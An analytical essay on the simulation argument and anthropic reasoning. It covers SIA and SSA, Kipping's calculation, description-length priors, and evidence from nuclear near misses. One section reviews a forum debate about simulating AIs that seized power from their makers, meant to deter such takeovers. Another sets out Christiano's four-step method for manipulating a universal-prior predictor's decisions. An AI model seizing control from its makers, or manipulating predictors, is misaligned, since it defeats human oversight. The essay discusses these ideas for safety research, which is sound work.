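For example, suppose that if you are unsimulated, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody runs simulations and a 10 per cent chance that there are 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Being unsimulated in a world without simulations is nine times as likely as being unsimulated in a world with them, and being simulated is a hundred times as likely. The odds that you are simulated are therefore 100 to (9 + 1), or ten to one, even though you began by thinking that simulations probably don't exist.

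Carlsmith accepts that the ratio between the last two weights must be 100, but he denies that we must keep the ratio between the first two at nine to one. When we learn of the argument, we could instead become much less confident that we are unsimulated people in a world full of simulations, for example by keeping the overall chance of simulations at 10 per cent.

| Possibility | 10% chance of simulations, assuming I am unsimulated | 10% chance of simulations overall |
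|---|---|---|
| No simulations, and I am unsimulated | 8.2% | 90% |
| Simulations, and I am unsimulated | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Simulations, and I am simulated | 90.9% | 9.9% |

The choice between the columns is close to the choice between SIA and SSA. Suppose both kinds of world contain the same number of unsimulated people, and the chance that simulations exist is 10 per cent before we count observers. SIA then gives the first column. SSA gives the second if the reference class is the people Thomas counts. Because Carlsmith prefers SIA, his reply is harder for him to use than it looks. He would have to say that the chance of simulations was far below 10 per cent before he counted anyone.

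The second column also has a drawback, because anyone who adopts it must think that if they are unsimulated, the chance that simulations exist is only about 0.1 per cent, whatever engineers and forecasters say. This isn't absurd if the only possible simulators are our descendants, since humanity may die out or lose interest. It is harder to accept for simulators in other universes, because we would have to be nearly certain that hardly any superintelligence anywhere runs histories like ours, and we can learn little about that from our prospects on Earth.

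Thomas's expected ratio isn't necessarily higher in a multiverse, because a multiverse also contains more unsimulated people like us, and they count in the ratio. If a million unsimulated histories resemble ours and foreign superintelligences simulate such histories only a thousand times, the ratio is one in a thousand. A superintelligence that wants statistics may need to simulate only a small sample, so having many foreign universes to study doesn't guarantee that simulated people outnumber unsimulated ones. And if the multiverse is infinite, Thomas's assumption of a finite population fails.

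Thomas considers the choice of whom to count the most delicate part of the argument. If we count only people with exactly our evidence, there may be very few simulated ones. If we count almost everyone who has ever lived, some of our other evidence probably bears on whether we are simulated. For example, we ordinarily think we know that the universe is over ten billion years old and mostly lifeless. Most simulated worlds probably aren't, since making a small world look old and large takes less computation than simulating one that really is. If we count only people whose worlds really are old and large, the expected ratio falls. If we count everyone whose world looks that way, our knowledge that ours really is old and large is further evidence that we are unsimulated.

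Thomas suggests that our evidence may include only how the world looks, in which case the problem disappears. Or perhaps we don't know how old the universe is, because most people who see what we see would be wrong about its age. The problem is smaller for a simulator that starts each history from its physical laws and computes at least a coarse version of the early universe, because more of its simulated people would have the long past they think they have.

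### Kipping's calculation

Kipping disagrees with the popular claim that we are almost certainly simulated, because it assumes that simulations exist. He compares two hypotheses. On the physical hypothesis, nobody ever simulates conscious beings. On the simulation hypothesis, one unsimulated civilisation runs simulations, some of which run their own, making N simulated worlds in total. He gives each hypothesis a prior probability of 1/2. Both predict that we exist, so our existence favours neither, and

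P(unsimulated) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/(N + 1) = ½ + 1/(2(N + 1))

With 99 simulated worlds, the probability that we are unsimulated is 50.5 per cent. The probability that we are simulated stays below 50 per cent however many simulated worlds there are. The result hardly changes if we also take into account that our world doesn't run simulations of this kind. If each civilisation that runs simulations runs λ of them and there are many levels of simulation, the probability that we are unsimulated becomes 1/(2 − 1/λ), or about 50.3 per cent for λ = 100.

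The limit of 50 per cent comes from the prior. Kipping puts two of Bostrom's three propositions, that civilisations die out and that they lose interest, into the physical hypothesis, since either would mean that there are no simulations. If we instead divide our belief evenly among the three propositions, as Bostrom suggests, the limit falls to a third. As with the cube factory, the result of an even division depends on how we describe the options. Kipping notes that one could also lower the figure by arguing that the simulation hypothesis is more complex.

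The limit also depends on not using SIA. The simulation hypothesis contains N + 1 worlds and the physical hypothesis only one, so if each world has the same number of people like us, SIA multiplies the weight of the simulation hypothesis by N + 1. The probability that we are unsimulated is then 2/(N + 2), or about two in a million when N is a million. Kipping expects his result to hold if we count people instead of worlds, which is true under SSA but not under SIA.

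Kipping and Bostrom both think that if we began running such simulations, we should conclude that we are almost certainly simulated. In Kipping's calculation, finding that we run simulations rules out the physical hypothesis, which had half of the probability. Suppose the unsimulated civilisation runs 100 simulations, each of which runs 100 more. Then 101 worlds run simulations, and only one of them is unsimulated. A civilisation that found itself running simulations would therefore raise its probability of being simulated from about 50 to 99 per cent.

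Thomas denies that such a discovery must have this effect. In the same example, 99 per cent of worlds run no simulations, so a simulated civilisation would be unlikely to find itself running any. To see how much this matters, we can add a third hypothesis, in which one civilisation runs 100 simulations, none of which runs any of its own. If each hypothesis gets a third of the probability and we otherwise follow Kipping's method, a civilisation that doesn't know whether its world runs simulations should think it 66 per cent likely that it is simulated. If it finds that its world runs them, the figure falls to 50 per cent. Under SIA it falls only from 99.97 to 98 per cent.

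Thomas's point is stronger if the simulators are in other universes. A superintelligence that samples histories has good reasons to stop each run before the people inside can build enormous computers. If our descendants ran vast numbers of simulations, that would therefore be evidence that they were not in one of its runs.

Kipping's model also needs changing for a multiverse because it has only one unsimulated civilisation, which must be running simulations if anyone is. Since we don't run any, his model implies that we are simulated if the simulation hypothesis is true. With many unsimulated civilisations, we could be one that runs none while superintelligences in other universes run a great many. If there are U unsimulated civilisations like ours and S simulated ones, the probability that we are unsimulated becomes ½ + ½ × U/(U + S). When U and S are equal, this probability is 75 per cent.

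Equal priors also become harder to defend, because Kipping's physical hypothesis would have to hold in every universe. In Alexander's multiverse it is almost certainly false, since some superintelligences there simulate people like us. The objection that perhaps nobody runs such simulations is therefore weak. A critic can still argue that these simulations are rare compared with the unsimulated histories they resemble.

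## Whether simulated worlds are simpler or more complex hypotheses

Kipping notes that one could lower the probability that we are simulated by arguing that the simulation hypothesis is more complex. Describing an unsimulated world requires only its own laws, while describing a simulated one also requires a host universe, a simulator inside it, and a decision to run this history rather than another. Under a simplicity prior, these additions make the simulation hypothesis less probable. If they take a hundred bits to describe, it starts out about 10^30 times less probable than its rival.

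The strength of this objection depends on what the prior applies to. If it applies to whole worlds, a universe that contains simulators may take no more bits to describe than one that doesn't. A description of our universe's laws and starting state doesn't need an extra line for each star, because the stars follow from them. If superintelligences that simulate histories also follow from them, the simulations need no extra lines either. Someone who combines such a prior with SIA can ignore the objection whenever the host universe has our laws.

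The objection is stronger if the prior applies to observations, as it does in UDASSA, which weights observers by description length. A program that outputs one person's experiences has to specify a universe and that person's location in it, and locating a simulated person may take a longer description than locating an unsimulated one.

### The two description lengths

Let K(A) be the length in bits of the shortest description of A, and K(A | B) its length for someone who already has B. "Laws" here includes the starting state. The two hypotheses then take these numbers of bits:

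- unsimulated: K(our laws) + K(our location | our laws)
- simulated: K(host laws) + K(simulator's location | host laws) + K(our run and our place in it | simulator)

The description of a simulated world can be shorter than that of an unsimulated one if the simulator is easy to find and uses much of its computing power to run histories like ours. The simulated description doesn't have to contain the whole unsimulated one, because the simulator already has a policy for sampling runs. If a kind of run occurs with probability q under that policy, picking it out takes only about log₂(1/q) bits, which is 10 bits for a kind that makes up one run in 1,024.

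The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres and the Earth about 10^21, so specifying the Earth by its position takes about 200 bits. If 10^24 planets resemble ours, about 120 of those bits are needed to locate one of them and the other 80 to specify which one is ours.

Suppose that a superintelligence under the same laws, preparing for rivals, has filled a thousandth of space with computers, and that a millionth of their computation simulates histories of planets like ours. The Center on Long-Term Risk guessed that share for planets about to colonise space. Finding one of these simulations would take about 30 bits. The program must also translate the computer's memory into experiences, which might take another 50 bits.

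A trader's universe might have simpler laws than ours, but the trader must also select our laws from all the others it could simulate. In the table, our laws take 500 bits to specify, the laws of the trader's universe take 100, and the trader samples the laws it simulates from a simplicity prior.

| Part of the description | Unsimulated | Rival under our laws | Foreign trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of the outermost universe | 500 | 500 | 100 |
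| Finding a planet like ours, or a run of one | 120 | 30 | 30 |
| Translating the computer's memory | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Picking our laws | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Picking our planet | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 700 | 660 | 760 |

With these figures, the rival's simulation is 40 bits shorter than the unsimulated description, which makes it about a trillion times as probable. The trader's simulation is 60 bits longer than the unsimulated description. The figures for laws and translation are guesses, and if translation took 100 bits instead of 50, the rival's simulation would also be longer.

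However, the trader's disadvantage is smaller than it looks. A trader has no reason to run laws that never produce a superintelligence. Let F be the total prior weight of the laws that do produce one, and w the prior weight of our own laws. A trader that samples only from those laws picks ours with probability w/F. The host also doesn't have to be one particular universe. All the universes that produce superintelligences are possible hosts, and together they weigh F, so if each contains such a trader, the combined weight of "some host runs our laws" is:

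F × w/F = w

This is exactly the weight that our laws have on their own. Specifying any particular host takes many extra bits, but there are enough possible hosts to make up for them. If only one in a thousand hosts contains a trader, the simulation hypothesis loses 10 bits. The remaining comparison is between the 120 bits needed to find a planet like ours and the 80 bits needed to find and translate a simulation of one.

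The cancellation requires foreign traders to use roughly the same simplicity prior over laws as we do. This assumption is unnecessary for simulators who live under our own laws. One view in the forum debate is that most simulations of us would come from neighbouring civilisations preparing to meet rivals.

All these lengths also depend on the programming language used for the descriptions. A translator program can convert descriptions from one language to another, so the lengths differ by at most the length of the translator. But if the translator takes 200 bits, changing the language could reverse any ranking in the table. Someone could even design a language in which a one-bit instruction means "simulate a planet". It is hard to find a principled reason to prefer one reasonable language to another, so a simplicity objection based on a difference of a few dozen bits can't settle the matter.

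### The entropy objection

The most detailed debate on this question took place in the comments on a forum post, *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024). The post proposes that if humans build a superintelligence that shares their values, they should later simulate AIs that have just seized power from their makers, and reward those that spared their makers. An AI that seized power in an unsimulated world would then have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. Like us, it would see a detailed world and have to ask whether somebody sampled it.

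Nate Soares (So8res), an AI risk researcher, objected that the simulators have to guess which worlds to run. If they spread their guesses evenly over 2^N worlds, the distribution has N bits of entropy, a measure of its spread, and each run has probability 2^-N of hitting a given world. If the AI gives probability p to being unsimulated in an ordinary branch of physics, Soares thinks it should give only about p × 2^-N to being in a simulation, unless the simulators run exponentially many simulations.

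Suppose N is 100 and the simulators make 2^40 runs, or about a trillion. The expected number of runs of a given world is

2^40 × 2^-100 = 2^-60

or about one in a billion billion. If the AI treats its own world as the given one, it will conclude that almost certainly nobody has simulated it.

Matolcsi replied that the unsimulated hypothesis also loses probability for specifying the same details. Before the AI looked around, it didn't know which of the 2^100 worlds an unsimulated history would produce either, so the probability that a single unsimulated history has exactly these details is 2^-100. Dividing the simulated hypothesis's 2^-60 by 2^-100 gives 2^40 simulated worlds for each unsimulated one, which is the ratio the AI started with.

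In his own example, half of all civilisations keep control of their AIs, and each of these later runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. There are two simulated takeovers for every unsimulated one, so an AI that knows only this should think it two-thirds likely that it is simulated. It then learns the strength of gravity on its planet, the number of eyes its makers have and the name of the person who built it. Some of these facts may be very unusual in unsimulated worlds, but the AI can't tell which, so it finds each fact equally likely on both hypotheses and stays at two thirds. Carlsmith treats the books on a shelf the same way in his Type 2 argument.

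A commenter called dxu argued against this reply by imagining the AI as a Solomonoff inductor, an ideal reasoner that weights programs as AIXI does. Some of these programs model a branching quantum universe and read the observations from one of its branches. Others model the same universe but are longer, because after picking a branch with a spacefaring civilisation in it, they must also find a particular simulation which that civilisation is running.

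Matolcsi thought that the two descriptions were equally long because each specifies a branch, a planet, and the AI's time and place. The planet is the Earth in one description and the server's planet in the other, where the AI's time and place are on the simulated Earth. He added that the simulators could replace the server with a real planet on which life evolves while they watch from space, in which case a simplicity prior would clearly give no reason to favour the Earth over the other planet.

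Soares accepted this for simulators that have only one simulation to run. But he said that if they could run any of 2^N simulations, the description also needs N bits to specify which one they ran. The disagreement is about these N bits, which are the last term of the simulated description length.

dxu also expected someone to answer that there are many more simulations than unsimulated worlds. The counter was that simulators arise late in history, after the quantum universe has split into exponentially more branches, and that many of those branches contain no simulators. That seems to count the cost of the branches without counting their number. After 30 further even splits, each branch takes 30 more bits to specify, but there are 2^30 of them, so together they weigh as much as the branch they came from. If a quarter of them contain simulators, the simulation hypothesis loses 2 bits, not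 30. The choice of what to run is potentially a much larger cost.

### How well the simulated worlds match the real ones

Both hypotheses pay for the details, but they need not pay equally. Let Q be the distribution of worlds that occur unsimulated, and S the distribution from which the simulators draw. Describing a typical unsimulated world takes, on average, the entropy of Q if one uses the right distribution, and the cross-entropy if one uses the simulators' distribution instead:

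- entropy: H(Q) = −Σ Q(x) log₂ Q(x)
- cross-entropy: H(Q, S) = −Σ Q(x) log₂ S(x)

The cross-entropy is never smaller than the entropy, and the simulation hypothesis needs more runs to make up the difference. When the two distributions are the same, the difference is zero and Matolcsi's reply works perfectly.

Suppose that for each unsimulated history, the simulators run about a trillion (2^40) simulations, spread evenly over 2^100 worlds, and that only some of those worlds can occur unsimulated. If a world can occur unsimulated, the odds that it is simulated are 2^(40 − gap) to one, where the gap is 100 minus the number of bits needed to pick out that world among those that can occur unsimulated.

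| Entropy of unsimulated worlds | Cross-entropy | Gap | Odds that a world that can occur unsimulated is simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 100 bits | 0 bits | a trillion to one |
| 80 bits | 100 bits | 20 bits | a million to one |
| 60 bits | 100 bits | 40 bits | even |
| 50 bits | 100 bits | 50 bits | one to a thousand |

The expected number of simulated runs of a given world is 2^-60 in every row. Soares's calculation is therefore correct, but finding how likely the AI is to be simulated also requires the probability that the world exists unsimulated.

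Soares expects a large gap because unsimulated worlds, like a gas that was once compressed into a corner, developed from one very orderly early state. Nearly all worlds that merely look plausible did not develop from such a state. To get close to the entropy of real physics, the simulators would have to start near the Big Bang.

But the table gives the odds for a reasoner that can tell which worlds could occur unsimulated. In the third row, only about one of the trillion simulated worlds is among the 2^60 that could occur unsimulated. A reasoner able to check would usually find that its world wasn't one of these and conclude that it was simulated. If its world was one of them, the odds would be even. A reasoner that can't check sees the same sort of world in every case, so its odds of being simulated stay at a trillion to one in favor. Its uncertainty is logical, because the laws of physics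 determine which worlds can occur, but working out the answer would take an enormous calculation.

dxu acknowledged that the argument depends on a reasoner that can distinguish a very good simulation from a perfect one, which no limited mind can do. We are certainly limited in this way. Nobody can work out whether 13.8 billion years of physics could have led to the books on a particular shelf. So the entropy objection gives us very little reason to think that we are unsimulated, unless the simulators' mistakes are large enough for us to notice.

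Soares also argued that an AI should trust the simplest explanation even when it can't do the calculation. He began with a more extreme doubt, which is that the AI can't rule out that its orderly past never happened and that its memories and surroundings are a chance arrangement of particles. But that hypothesis has to specify the arrangement particle by particle, so it explains nothing. The hypothesis of an orderly past only has to specify which branch of physics the AI is in, while the simulation hypothesis has to specify both the branch and the run. He concluded that the AI should believe the simplest of the three, though he found this step inelegant and said that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how minds much smaller than the universe should reason. His argument works well against the chance arrangement but less well against a good simulation, because specifying the AI's own branch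 takes bits for the same details as specifying the run.

Oliver Habryka, another commenter, first suggested that an AI with a good prior could tell whether it was the kind that exists only in simulations. Soares answered that the simulators would discard any AI that could tell. Simulators that want to influence an AI have a reason to do this, but a trader that wants statistics doesn't. If its simulations contain minds that could never exist outside a simulation, its estimates are wrong whether or not those minds can tell they are simulated.

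Matolcsi offered to bet $100 on the question, with judges whom both sides trusted. Soares changed his mind about two points while they were discussing the terms in private, and they never ran the bet. First, he accepted that the simulators' distribution need not have more entropy than physics in any relevant sense. The simulations run on computers in ordinary branches of physics, so a description of the branch can also specify which simulation runs there. The simulators could also wait until a nearby alien species was about to launch an AI and use that AI as their sample, which would have almost the same entropy as an unsimulated world. Second, he granted that even if the entropy was large, AIs should accept the simulators' offer as long as the simulations were convincing and the AIs in them had the same range of values.

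The concession didn't persuade dxu. If simulators run only a tiny fraction of the worlds they consider possible, an ideal reasoner may find that its exact world occurs in one branch of physics and that no simulator anywhere ran it. It would then know it was not simulated. Soares agreed that a superintelligence would be hard to fool in practice, but thought using real aliens as samples avoided the difficulty.

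The argument about acausal trade therefore depends heavily on how accurately the trader samples. A trader that has the right laws and computes each history in full creates no gap. It creates one if it starts runs partway through, computes them coarsely or is wrong about which laws are common. Deliberate uneven sampling does much less harm. The simulator that gave 36 per cent of its runs to the unstable 10 per cent of histories shortened the description of each unstable world by about 1.8 bits and lengthened that of each stable one by about half a bit.

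The simulators' similarity to us also matters. Soares pointed out that the civilisations most like ours would know best what to simulate, but would mostly share our fate and so have no resources to run simulations. Plenty of more distant civilisations survive, but they have to guess what to simulate. Foreign traders are the most distant. Any one of their runs has little chance of reproducing our exact history, so the argument relies on there being many such traders with an accurate prior.

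### Simulators that influence the universal prior

So far the simulators have been indifferent to how easily anyone could describe their runs. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, considered simulators that care about this in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?* The universal prior, which a Solomonoff inductor uses, is the universal distribution from UDASSA applied to streams of data. It gives a string of data x the weight

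M(x) = Σ 2^-|p|

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the program's length in bits. The formula sets no limit on how long a program may run, so a short program can specify a simple universe, let life evolve in it, and eventually output something which that life has written.

Christiano's argument can be put in four steps:

1. Someone uses the universal prior to predict a stream of data, such as the images from a camera, and makes important decisions based on the predictions.
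2. Some short programs run simple universes and read their output from a place that takes few bits to specify.
3. Intelligent beings take control of some of these universes, work out that such programs exist, and find the places that the programs read.
4. They write the camera's past images there, so that their program matches the data, and follow them with whatever "prediction" would lead to the decision they want.

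Programs that describe the camera directly have to specify where it is in its universe, and nobody built it in a place that is easy to specify. The beings in step 4 choose an easily specified place for their output. They also concentrate their weight on imitating streams that guide important decisions, rather than data from empty space.

In the earlier calculation about host universes, the weight of all the possible hosts roughly cancels the bits needed to pick the camera's laws, so the size of this advantage depends mainly on addresses. Suppose it takes 120 bits to find an important predictor in a typical universe and 30 bits to find a place where the beings write. Their programs are then 90 bits shorter than the direct ones. If they control such places in only one universe in a thousand, the advantage falls by about 10 bits to 80, and the predictor would still assign almost all its probability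 to its data having come from them.

One objection is that a direct program can use the same trick. It can run the camera's universe and search for a place where someone is using data to make an important decision, instead of giving the camera's position. If the instructions for this search take 40 bits, the beings' lead falls from 90 bits to 10, and if they take fewer than 30, it disappears. The argument therefore depends on importance being hard to define in a short program but easy for intelligent beings to recognise. That is plausible, since people routinely recognise important decisions without having a short definition of them, but it is far from certain that the difference amounts to dozens of bits.

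Another objection is that the beings need enormous computing power. They have to work out what the camera has seen, which may mean simulating a universe as rich as ours. The universal prior doesn't penalise this, but a predictor could use one that does, for example by taking off one bit of weight each time the running time doubles. If the beings' program takes 2^100 times as many steps as the direct one, it loses 100 more bits than the direct one, which is more than its lead. Any real predictor would have to limit running times in some way, because no computer can calculate the universal prior exactly.

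That also raises a doubt about the motive, because if nobody can use the universal prior, the beings may have nobody to influence. A defender can reply that a sufficiently intelligent predictor might approximate the prior by reasoning about what it contains, without running the programs. But such a predictor could also conclude that some of the programs are attempts to manipulate it, and ignore them.

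The beings may also want different decisions. Groups with opposite aims would push the prediction in opposite directions, although they might settle on a compromise of the kind Oesterheld describes. Disagreement reduces their influence on the decision, but it doesn't return any weight to the direct programs, because each group still has to match the camera's past images.

Even a simulator that never tries to influence anyone can gain or lose weight as data arrive. For any computable distribution S, the universal prior satisfies

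M(x) ≥ c × 2^-K(S) × S(x)

where c is a constant that depends only on the language. If a simulator's policy predicts our observations as well as real physics does, the cost of describing the simulator stays fixed however much we observe. If the policy does worse by an average of d bits per observation, the simulation hypothesis falls behind by d bits each time. An error of a thousandth of a bit would amount to 100 bits after 100,000 observations. An ideal reasoner would notice this, but people don't know the probabilities that real physics gives to their experiences precisely enough to detect it.

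Christiano's argument is about what a certain predictor would believe, and it applies to data whether or not any simulated person experiences them. It bears on our own position only under a rule like UDASSA. Under such a rule, a simulator could give its simulated people more weight by recording their experiences at an address that takes fewer bits to specify. Moving a record from a 150-bit address to a 50-bit one would multiply its weight by 2^100 without any more runs. Under SIA, which ignores addresses, the move would make no difference. A trader that only wants statistics has no reason to shorten the addresses, and its simulated people may be deep in the memory of a computer that is itself hard to locate.

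## What our observations would be evidence of

Description lengths and counting rules give a prior probability that we are simulated, and the details of the world we observe can change it. If we are simulated, those details are also evidence about the simulator, because what we see depends partly on its decisions.

### The logical past

Our logical past is everything that the computation producing our experience depends on. If nobody simulates us, it is roughly our physical past, meaning the laws of nature, the universe's starting state and the events since then that have affected us. If a superintelligence simulates us, our logical past also includes its reasons for running simulations and its sampling policy, neither of which appears in the history we remember.

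We can also remember events that are missing from our logical past. Suppose a simulator starts a run in 1990 and invents everything before then. People in the run remember the Second World War and own photographs of it, but nobody computed the war. Their memories depend only on the simulator's description of the war.

The phrase has no standard definition. It comes from informal talk of "logical time" among people who study decision theory, often in connection with Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box alone and leave a second box containing a thousand dollars. *Saving Time* (2021), a post from MIRI, an institute that studies the theory of safe AI, observes that we want to think of the choice as coming before the predictor fills the box, although it physically comes after. This hints at a second kind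 of time.

Abram Demski's *Logical Time* describes a chess player who imagines moving a bishop, sees that the move loses, and plays something else. The real game is logically later than the imagined one because it depends on how the imagined one went. Demski offers logical time only as an aid to intuition and doesn't want anyone to define it formally. A commenter uses "logical past" for imagined rounds of a game that a player learns from as if they had happened.

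The meaning used here is narrower, and close to the one in the post *time is homogeneous sequentially composable determination*, where one step of a computation comes before another if the second needs the result of the first. For example, a program that sorts a list by sorting each half has to finish the halves before it can sort the whole.

MIRI calls time "loopy", and two players who predict each other do each seem to come after the other. A single run of a simulation contains no such loop, even though the simulator both decides which people exist and learns from what they do. A simulator that works in rounds, like the tester of the poker program, uses the results of early runs to choose later ones. Someone in a later run may have thousands of other versions of their own history in their logical past, but the results of their own run affect only later rounds.

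Our observations could be evidence of what the simulator expects to find in other universes, because its beliefs about those universes are in our logical past, though the universes themselves are not.

### From the simulator's needs to what we see

A simulator's needs shape its sampling policy, the policy determines which histories contain observers, and each history determines what its observers see. We can reason backward from what we see to the simulator's needs, but the evidence weakens at each step.

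For example, suppose a simulator preparing for rivals devotes half of its runs to civilisations that arise early in the history of the universe, while a trader with foreign partners devotes a tenth. If we knew that one of the two was simulating us, and thought them equally likely, learning that we were early would raise the probability that it was the one preparing for rivals to 83 per cent. If half of all traders also devoted half of their runs to early civilisations, the average for traders would be 30 per cent, and the probability would rise to only 62.5 per cent.

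To find out whether an observation supports the simulation hypothesis at all, we need its probability under both hypotheses:

odds of being simulated after the observation = odds before × P(observation | simulated) / P(observation | unsimulated)

The two probabilities on the right, called likelihoods, are the share of simulated people otherwise like us who would observe what we do, and the same share for unsimulated people. If a trader samples histories as often as they occur, the two shares are equal and the odds don't change. So our observations can be evidence that we are simulated only if the sampling doesn't match those frequencies, or if the simulator makes mistakes or stops some runs early.

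If we might be in the simulator that gave 36 per cent of its runs to the unstable 10 per cent of histories, what we observe should change how likely we think that is. Someone who starts at even odds of being simulated should raise that probability to 78 per cent if their history is unstable and lower it to 42 per cent if it is stable.

### Why ruined societies may go unsimulated

The best-developed case concerns nuclear war. Buck Shlegeris's *How good is humanity at coordination?* (2020) describes two reactions to the history of nuclear weapons. Some people see many near misses and reckless decisions, and conclude that humans can't handle extremely dangerous technology. Others point out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon or set one off by accident since 1945, and conclude that humans handle it well.

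Shlegeris leans towards the first view and defends it by comparing likelihoods. He might have given a clean record a 30 per cent chance. If the optimists gave it 90 per cent, a clean record favours them by three to one. But he thinks they would have given about 5 per cent to each of many reckless acts that he would have given 30 per cent, so each of those acts that did happen favours him by six to one.

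In the comments, Rafael Harth suggested that the clean record is a survivorship effect. Perhaps most branches of the quantum multiverse had a nuclear war, but few people are left in them to notice. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* makes a similar argument about any historic threat that would have left far fewer people alive. Shlegeris replied that a nuclear war would probably have left survivors, so the fact that we don't live in a damaged world is still some evidence against his view.

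Daniel Kokotajlo answered that the argument works even if people survive the war, as long as the damaged society is unlikely to be simulated. Eli Tyre connected this to Tallinn's talk: if most simulations of our era exist to find superintelligences to talk to or trade with, the simulator may stop a run once a war makes a superintelligence unlikely. Kokotajlo gave three reasons why a ruined society might be a poor trading partner. It may never rebuild, it may take so long that waiting to find out isn't worth the computation, or it may rebuild in a way that leaves it with less to offer. If ruined societies are rarely simulated, nearly everyone in our position might live in a civilisation that didn't have a nuclear war, even if most civilisations in our position do. He wasn't sure the argument was correct, and tentatively concluded that people should still plan as if nuclear war were unlikely.

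Only the first of these reasons justifies leaving a ruined society out completely. If societies that rebuild produce superintelligences with unusual values, a trader that leaves those societies out will misjudge the distribution of values. It would do better to simulate them, but less often. Suppose an ordinary branch covers thirty years, a ruined society needs three hundred, and computation is proportional to time. The ruined society then takes ten times as much computation, and the standard rule from survey statistics gives it about a third as many runs, other things being equal. A simulator preparing for rivals has even less reason to leave out a ruined society, because a delay of a few centuries hardly affects how much space a civilisation can occupy over billions of years.

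### Finnveden's example without simulations

Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, used an example without simulations to show how much the answer depends on the counting rule. He began with a 50 per cent probability that humans are relatively competent, and gave each hypothesis three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | If humans are competent | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone survives | 70% | 10% |
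| Only 5 per cent survive | 20% | 20% |
| Everyone dies | 10% | 70% |

He assumed a finite multiverse in which all these outcomes occur in the stated proportions, and a reference class of people alive in the current year. Under SSA, the update depends on the share of those people who live in an undamaged world. This is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05), or 98.6 per cent, if humans are competent, and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2 × 0.05), or 90.9 per cent, if they aren't. The two shares are so similar that seeing an undamaged world raises the probability of competence only from 50 to about 52 per cent. Under SIA, the update depends on the number of people who see an undamaged world. There are seven times as many if humans are competent, so the probability rises to 87.5 per cent.

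Finnveden didn't present the figures as his own estimates, and he saw no good reason to restrict the reference class to people alive this year. That restriction makes a large difference to the SSA result. If the class includes the roughly 92 billion humans who have died as well as the 8 billion who would be alive without a war, SSA gives about 87 per cent, almost the same as SIA.

The 52 per cent figure also depends on every outcome being real somewhere. If there is only one Earth and history took only one course, then under SSA we compare two possible worlds in which everyone survived. Their prior probabilities are 35 and 5 per cent, and everyone in the reference class sees the same thing in both, so the probability of competence is again 87.5 per cent. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues against the view, held by some writers, that any estimate of risk from the historical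 record is biased by catastrophes that nobody could survive to observe.

### Fixed runs and quotas

Kokotajlo's suggestion also needs an assumption about how the simulator decides when it has run enough histories. Suppose war is either rare, with 90 per cent of civilisations avoiding it, or common, with only 10 per cent avoiding it. Suppose also that the two are equally likely before we count observers, and that the simulator stops any run in which a war breaks out. The odds that SIA gives once we see that we have avoided war depend on what the simulator holds fixed when deciding how many histories to run.

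| What the simulator holds fixed | Surviving runs if war is rare | Surviving runs if war is common | Odds that war is rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 started runs | 900 | 100 | 9 to 1 |
| Computation for 1,000 complete runs | 947 | 182 | 5.2 to 1 |
| A quota of 900 surviving runs | 900 | 900 | 1 to 1 |

If the simulator starts a fixed number of runs, our clean record is as strong evidence that war is rare as it would be without simulations. With a quota, the same number of people see a clean record whether war is common or rare, so SIA leaves the odds even. The middle row assumes that a run that ends in war uses half as much computation as a complete one. If war is common, the simulator uses the computation left over from stopped runs to start new ones, which partly makes up for the shortfall in people who see a clean record.

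In the last row, the clean record is still evidence that war is rare, but an opposite effect cancels it. To get 900 survivors, the simulator has to start 1,000 runs if war is rare and 9,000 if it is common. Under SIA, people in 1945 should therefore think war is nine times as likely to be common as rare. Avoiding war for the following decades favours war being rare by nine to one, which makes the odds even.

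A trader might reasonably prefer a quota, because it needs a certain number of superintelligences to learn what share of them return favours, and a run in which civilisation fails adds none to the sample. It also needs to know how often civilisations fail, but it could estimate that from cruder runs.

SSA can give the opposite result. Suppose the reference class contains everyone in every started run, and each run counts equally. Then 900 out of 1,000 runs have a clean record if war is rare, compared with 900 out of 9,000 if it is common. The odds are therefore nine to one in favor of war being rare, even with the quota.

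The calculation so far leaves out unsimulated people. Suppose 1,000 unsimulated civilisations reach the nuclear age, of which 900 avoid war if war is rare and 100 avoid it if war is common. Under SIA, we add the 900 or the 100 to the quota.

| Quota of surviving runs | Clean records if war is rare | Clean records if war is common | Probability that war is rare | Probability that we are simulated |
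|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 90% | 0% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 200 | 83% | 17% |
| 900 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 64% | 64% |
| 9,000 | 9,900 | 9,100 | 52% | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,900 | 1,000,100 | 50% | 99.95% |

In every row, someone who knew they were unsimulated would still give nine to one odds that war is rare. The overall probability that war is rare falls only because a larger quota makes it less likely that we are unsimulated. If the simulator fixes the number of started runs instead, adding unsimulated civilisations doesn't change this probability, because someone who knew whether they were simulated or not would give nine to one odds that war is rare in either case.

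Other evidence about war then also bears on whether we are simulated. Suppose 80 per cent of civilisations that avoid war have many near misses if war is common, and 20 per cent do if it is rare. With a quota of 900, seeing many near misses lowers the probability that war is rare from 64 to 31 per cent. It also raises the probability that we are simulated from 64 to 78 per cent, because avoiding war when war is common happens much more often in the simulator's sample than outside it. The example assumes that a simulator with this policy exists, and the adjustment should be smaller if that is in doubt.

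### The objection that this is not evidence

All these calculations treat our survival and our place among other observers as evidence. *Not Even Evidence*, a forum post, argues that this leads to absurd results. In its example, there are a million exact copies of you, too far apart for any signal to pass between them. One hypothesis is that they all keep having the same experiences, and the other is that all but one see a pink pop-up on their screens. If you don't see the pop-up, SSA favours the first hypothesis by a million to one.

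The post then describes how you could use this to learn about places that can't affect you. You send out probes that carry a program for simulating you and drift permanently out of contact. Any probe that sees a certain event makes an enormous number of copies of you and shows them the pop-up. If you see no pop-up, SSA implies that probably no probe saw the event, even though no information from the probes has reached you.

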